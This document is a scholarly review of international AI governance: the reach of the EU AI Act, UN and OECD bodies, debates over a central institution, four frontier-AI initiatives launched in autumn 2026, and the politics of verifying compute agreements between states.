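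Some parts of the AI Act are much more likely than others to spread through the market, because AI products are easier to adapt to some rules than to others. A developer can show an extra notice only to European users at little cost. A rule about training data is harder to confine to Europe, because the developer would have to train a second model. The rules for high-risk systems have hardly had a chance to spread, since the 2026 revision postponed them.

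A similar law abroad would not prove EU influence either, because governments could reach similar rules without pressure from Brussels. The same article describes a view of regulation as cooperation, in which governments often pursue similar aims, such as health and safety, and share an interest in common standards. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to know whether foreign lawmakers borrowed the EU's wording and whether companies changed their products outside Europe because of the Act.

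Almost every government can take part at the UN. Speakers in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI twice in 2017, but it came up in about 39 speeches in 2023. The following year the Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one promoted by the United States and the other by China. Each led to a supporting group of states. The United States and Morocco headed one with about 70 participants, and China and Zambia headed the other with about 80. Natorski sees countries tending to divide between the Global North and the Global South.

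In 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence, while the Dialogue, which met in Geneva in July 2026, brings together governments and other participants to discuss policy. Neither can issue binding rules. Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons, held since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, had produced no treaty by mid-2025.

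### What the bodies value

According to Guey and colleagues, the regime-complex article maps how institutions relate to one another but not what they value. It also stops before the newest bodies appeared. To fill the first gap, they scored how strongly each of their fifteen instruments and institutions emphasises various principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

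A negative result means a text leans towards rights and safety. A separate score, from 0 to 2, measures how much the text emphasises closing the global gap in AI capacity.

| Institution or instrument | Who may join | Orientation | Emphasis on the global gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | States in the region | −2.0 | 0 |
| Council of Europe convention | States sharing its values | −1.5 | 0 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | States sharing its values | −1.5 | 0 |
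| OECD AI Principles | States with sufficient capability | −1.0 | 0 |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Any state | +1.0 | 2 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (proposed by China) | Any state | +2.0 | 2 |

The index subtracts one set of aims from the other, so a text that stresses both development and rights can score zero, as can one that stresses neither. The UN scores zero even though Guey and colleagues find a strong development agenda there alongside human rights. They coded the Chinese proposal from a founding statement, which tends to be broader than a negotiated text. They did not formally test whether other coders would give the same scores.

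The contrast is clearer on development, where none of the eight Western-led instruments in the sample gets the top score for closing the global gap, while six of the other seven do. Several of the Western-led instruments also have the most developed organisations.

### Overlapping mandates and missing authority

The international bodies overlap most in their general principles. Japan, for example, follows the OECD principles, supported UNESCO's recommendation, launched the Hiroshima process and signed the Council of Europe's convention. All four texts connect AI governance with human rights, so for Japan the overlap is mostly repetition. Conflicts are more likely where governments disagree about the purpose of cooperation, as in the dispute over sovereignty at UNESCO. The field has no hierarchy, so nobody has the authority to settle a conflict between two bodies.

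The mandates also leave gaps. The OECD, UNESCO, the G7 and the new UN bodies can recommend, monitor or convene, but they cannot order a developer to withdraw a system, and adding another set of principles would not change that. The EU can order a withdrawal only within its own market, and the Council of Europe's convention relies on the states that ratify it to regulate companies.

Military AI is the largest gap. No international body can stop a government from using it, and both the AI Act and the convention exclude national defence. NATO has an AI strategy for its members, and the United States launched a non-binding political declaration on responsible military use that 58 states had endorsed by the end of 2024. The Netherlands and South Korea have hosted summits on military AI, known as REAIM, and took the subject to the UN General Assembly.

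### The Handbook and the role of states

Furendal and Lundgren's *Handbook on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains 24 chapters on these institutions and how to judge them. In the introduction, they define global governance as the formal and informal arrangements, including norms, networks and practices, through which people organise collective action beyond the nation state. The book covers the changing efforts to shape AI through cross-border cooperation and regulation. A dataset of institutions cannot easily cover this whole field, because a practice shared among AI developers has no charter or membership list.

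The book keeps the 2023 agenda's division between empirical and normative research. On the empirical side, Tallberg (2026), in *Theorizing global AI governance*, proposes four explanations for the emerging rules: power, interests, norms and domestic politics. The 2023 list had non-state actors in place of domestic politics. He also recommends studying the consequences of governance, especially whether the rules work, who gains from them and whether people regard them as legitimate, none of which a map of institutions can show.

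Erman and Furendal (2026) take a normative approach in *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*. They argue that debate has emphasised ethical principles and neglected political legitimacy, and they ask what AI governance should control, who should have a say, and how legitimate governance should come about. The membership data provide an empirical counterpart to the second question. Elsewhere in the book, Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji write about the place of the global majority in AI governance, Huw Roberts and Marta Ziosi about technical standards, and Terrence Chapman about technology corporations.

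Natorski argues in his chapter that states still dominate international meetings on AI, even though organizers usually call these meetings "multi-stakeholder". The term suggests that companies, experts and campaign groups take part on much the same terms as governments. In his account, states set the agenda, negotiate the final text and take responsibility for implementing it, while the other groups mostly take part in consultations.

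Lundgren has good evidence for the negotiating stage. More than 2,000 delegates attended the first REAIM summit in The Hague in 2023, but the Dutch government had prepared and negotiated the joint text beforehand. The Council of Europe consulted civil society and companies on its convention, then held the most sensitive negotiations behind closed doors at the request of the United States. Negotiators of the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact also kept talks among governments separate from consultations with everyone else. China and the G77, a coalition of developing countries, had insisted on a "States-led process".

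Natorski's result follows partly from his choice of cases. He defines multilateralism as coordination among three or more states, so governments were bound to be prominent. Control over the final text also doesn't show whose preferences went into it. A minister may arrive at a closed meeting with a position that a company helped write, and Natorski acknowledges that companies and other groups might influence governments indirectly.

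His argument is also about control over international commitments, so it doesn't answer Chesterman's point that companies hold much of the power over AI itself. Natorski leaves open whether competing companies could build their own lasting framework, largely outside state authority.

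## 2025–2026: Fragmentation and agreements on frontier AI

The international bodies that deal with AI overlap in members and tasks, and none has authority over the rest. Researchers disagree about whether governments should replace this arrangement with a central institution or keep the separate bodies and make them work together better.

### One institution or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) draw on the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree.

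Their case for centralisation rests mainly on power and cost. The World Trade Organization is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental policy has no comparable central body, and its treaties have sometimes worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. Separate forums also duplicate staff and meetings, and poorer states and campaign groups are least able to afford to attend them all.

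Large institutions can also be slow, as trade negotiations show. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. The round of talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut among 125 parties. Cihon and colleagues expect similar trouble with AI, because a few states have a much larger stake in it than others and companies know more about it than governments do. The companies a central body regulates could also come to influence it, since lobbyists would have only one institution to target. Its founders would have to choose between strict rules, which keep powerful states away, and weak ones, which achieve little. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement removed most legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the country later left.

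Cihon and colleagues warn against committing to a bad design too early. Institutions are hard to reform, and a failed one can block better proposals, which they call "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend that researchers first monitor whether the existing bodies contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps without central direction. They also concede that the real problem may be rivalry between states, which a new organisation would not remove.

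In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) reject a central body more firmly. Many proposals for such a body are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. Roberts and colleagues reply that AI has no bottleneck comparable to nuclear material and that experts don't agree on which harms matter most. The IAEA, created in 1957, also gained substantive powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

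Roberts and colleagues would instead strengthen the existing "weak" regime complex by aligning the bodies' goals, improving information exchange and creating ways to resolve conflicts between them. As a stopgap, the OECD could supply expert advice on AI's economic and social effects. Because many states might ignore a mostly European organisation, they suggest that the more representative G20 could delegate specific projects to the OECD, as it has done with international tax policy. They cite climate policy as a precedent for their approach, since governments turned to action at many levels after failing to reach a central agreement in Copenhagen in 2009.

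This is probably easier to start than a new agency, but it depends on much the same political will. Roberts and colleagues themselves report that fewer than a quarter of the states that adopted UNESCO's recommendation had worked with UNESCO to put its policy tools into practice. Better coordination among secretariats would not make the other states do so. The argument about bottlenecks is also weaker for frontier AI than for AI in general, because frontier developers need large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count.

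*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposed dividing AI governance into four tasks: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing the benefits of AI, and protecting collective security. Membership could differ by task. Almost every state might take part in a scientific assessment, for example, while a smaller group with the relevant capabilities dealt with a security problem. Existing organisations would take on most of the work, and governments would create new ones where necessary.

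Klein and Patrick acknowledge that nobody would be in charge of the whole system, which could leave gaps and duplication, and that dissatisfied states could set up rival bodies. They cite cyberspace as an example of discord among major powers producing extreme fragmentation. They propose that governments address these problems by agreeing on shared principles from the outset, but the existing bodies already have many broad principles.

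Lundgren and his co-authors mostly describe fragmentation. Their 2023 agenda named forum choice and contradictory texts as things researchers should look for, but did not conclude that AI needs a central institution. The later regime-complex article is also descriptive, but the similarity it reports between the bodies' work suggests that Klein and Patrick's division of labour will not emerge unless governments plan it.

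### Four initiatives in ten weeks

Governments and companies launched several initiatives on frontier AI in autumn 2026, which allow an early test of these arguments.

On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement (full text in President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. By 25 September, the number of countries had risen to 26, not including the United States or China (Perspektif, *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı*, 2026).

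President Trump instead signed a voluntary agreement with six American companies on 29 September. The White House Accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and reports that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

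France published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) on 9 November. The Dutch version, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of test methods and results, and better reporting of serious incidents. Developers also promised to maintain ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. They agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text has no deadlines or penalties. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

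Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported this in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His request has no signatories.

| Initiative | Who joined | Notable absences | Binding? | Means of checking |
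|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission president at launch; 26 countries four days later | United States, China | No | None; signatories want UN members to explore an institution for this |
| White House Accord, 29 September | The US president and six American companies | All other governments; Microsoft; all foreign developers | No | Internal controls and outside audits |
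| Paris Call, 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies | United States, China, Google, Meta | No | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| UN appeal, 23 November | Addressed to all countries | Not applicable | No | Independent oversight, if governments create it |

The monitoring criteria that Cihon and colleagues proposed give a mixed result. The texts do not directly contradict each other, since a company can hire auditors under the White House Accord and also share test results under the Paris Call. There is also some coordination, as the Paris signatories cited the Call for Control and the G7's Hiroshima process and want to use an existing international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI. Roberts and colleagues recommended building on existing work in this way.

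But the participants differ widely. Of the 24 countries that signed the Paris Call or the launch version of the Call for Control, only five (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) signed both. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to sign in both Washington and Paris. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI made commitments only to their own government, as critics of fragmentation would expect when companies can choose among forums.

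The largest gap also remains, since none of the initiatives lets one government check what is happening in another country's laboratories. The Call for Control raised the idea of an institution for this, while the Paris signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. The initiatives also did not divide the work by function. The three signed texts all deal with testing or auditing and say little about how poorer countries would share in the benefits. It is too early, after a few weeks, to judge whether coordination will improve, but governments have so far been quicker to agree on texts than to give institutions authority.

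### What explains the four initiatives

The four explanations in the 2023 agenda (power, interests, ideas and non-state actors) fit these initiatives to different degrees. The following interpretation uses those categories but is not a finding by Lundgren or his co-authors.

The signatories' interests best explain the Call for Control. Most signatories govern countries that do not build the leading models but would suffer if one caused serious harm. They asked for what they lack, including incident reports, trusted evaluation and access to expertise. Shared values are a less likely explanation because the group includes such different countries as Denmark, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, although all of them endorsed the principle of human control.

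The White House Accord fits the explanation based on non-state actors, because the companies had access to the president and kept much of the responsibility for regulating themselves. It is also consistent with the suspicion that companies use voluntary codes to avoid regulation. The explanation would look much weaker if Washington later made the commitments binding over the companies' objections. Power also matters, because a government competing with China has its own reasons to avoid rules that might slow its companies down.

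The involvement of non-state actors may also explain the cautious wording of the Paris Call. Seven weeks earlier, in the Call for Control, governments acting without companies had called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". The Paris Call, which companies also signed, made independent evaluation conditional. This comparison suggests that companies influenced the text but doesn't prove it. France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed in Paris but were not among the first signatories of the Call for Control, so they may have wanted softer language themselves. The Paris Call is also more demanding in one respect, because it asks developers to be able to shut down models during training, which the earlier text did not. Successive drafts would show who requested each change.

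Ideas explain the UN appeal best, because Guterres cannot compel states to act and has to persuade them that independent oversight is the appropriate response. It is not yet clear whether governments will accept such oversight when it requires them to give something up.

Power best explains why neither the United States nor China joined the two multinational texts, because they have the most to lose from outside limits on frontier AI. An agreement without them could still improve testing methods, but it could not assure either country that the other was showing restraint.

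### Lundgren's projects on frontier AI

Lundgren has turned to this problem of assurance. His curriculum vitae lists a 2025 grant of 180,000 kronor from the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation for "Politics of Verification in Frontier AI Governance", on which he is one of the principal investigators. This project initiation grant is 3% of what the foundation gave his earlier AI project, so it probably pays for planning more than for data collection. The University of Gothenburg's *Magnus Lundgren* page also names him as principal investigator of "Governing Frontier AI", funded by Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a Swedish foundation for the humanities and social sciences. Neither document describes how the projects will work or lists any results.

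The subject connects with Lundgren's older interest in weapons. He did his military service as a specialist in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, worked briefly as an analyst at the UN's disarmament office in 2006, and wrote a chapter on the role of chairs in multilateral negotiations for a book on nuclear diplomacy published in 2025.

He also belongs to a working group at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala, which studies nuclear disarmament. According to Uppsala University's *International AI Governance*, Sophia Hatz leads the group, and Lundgren is one of five members. They study how AI affects the risk of nuclear conflict, what AI policy can learn from nuclear governance, and how AI might help with disarmament. The group's other publications are not evidence of his views.

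### Why verification is a political problem

A state that limits its AI development wants proof that its rivals are doing the same. To give them similar proof, it may have to expose military plans, company secrets or the design of its models. Inspectors could also help a rival find weaknesses to attack. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff.

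The tradeoff can prevent an agreement that both sides would otherwise want. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state gains 10 if its rival keeps to a limit and loses 6 by complying itself. If *p* is the probability that the rival complies and *s* is the state's loss from exposing secrets, the agreement is worth 10*p* − 6 − *s* to the state.

| Arrangement | *p* | *s* | Value of the agreement |
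|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0.50 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Inspectors see everything | 1.00 | 5 | −1.0 |
| Inspectors learn only whether the state complied | 0.95 | 1 | +2.5 |

The state would refuse an agreement with no inspection or with intrusive inspection, but would accept the one that protects most of its secrets. The AI leader's secrets may be more valuable than its rival's. If *s* were 4 for the leader, even that agreement would be worth −0.5 to it, and it would refuse.

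Harack and colleagues propose a technical way to reduce *s*. Both states would first inspect the hardware in the data centres that the agreement covers. While a model trains or runs, this hardware produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that matches only the underlying data but doesn't reveal them. The inspected state then sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both states have built and secured together. The other state's tests run on the data there, and the commitment proves that these are the data the model used. Each state receives the result without seeing the other's data or tests.

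Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on computations in data centres, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. They reached this conclusion under pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can split the training of a large model among many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. The scheme still needs further research, especially into whether its security would withstand the most capable attackers.

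Even with a working system, governments would have to negotiate where to put the neutral data centre, how certain they need to be about compliance, how long inspectors must wait before checking sensitive work, and whether to include older chips and powerful gaming hardware. Each choice helps some states more than others. The audits under the White House Accord avoid these questions, but an auditor hired by an American company would do little to reassure Beijing.

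Governments must also decide who inspects. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms-control agreements. The parties inspected each other directly in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements, but in only 53% of those in agreements with more parties, where international bodies carried out the rest. This suggests that an American–Chinese agreement on AI would be more likely to rely on direct inspection than on the kind of institution envisaged in the Call for Control.

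The evidence is limited because several mechanisms can come from the same treaty, so a few heavily inspected treaties could produce much of the pattern. International bodies also handled nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, which deal with suspected violations, so they may be more useful when trust breaks down. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight between governments and AI laboratories while preparing an international inspectorate. However, their data cover states inspecting other states, and a government can compel a laboratory on its own territory in ways it cannot compel a rival power.
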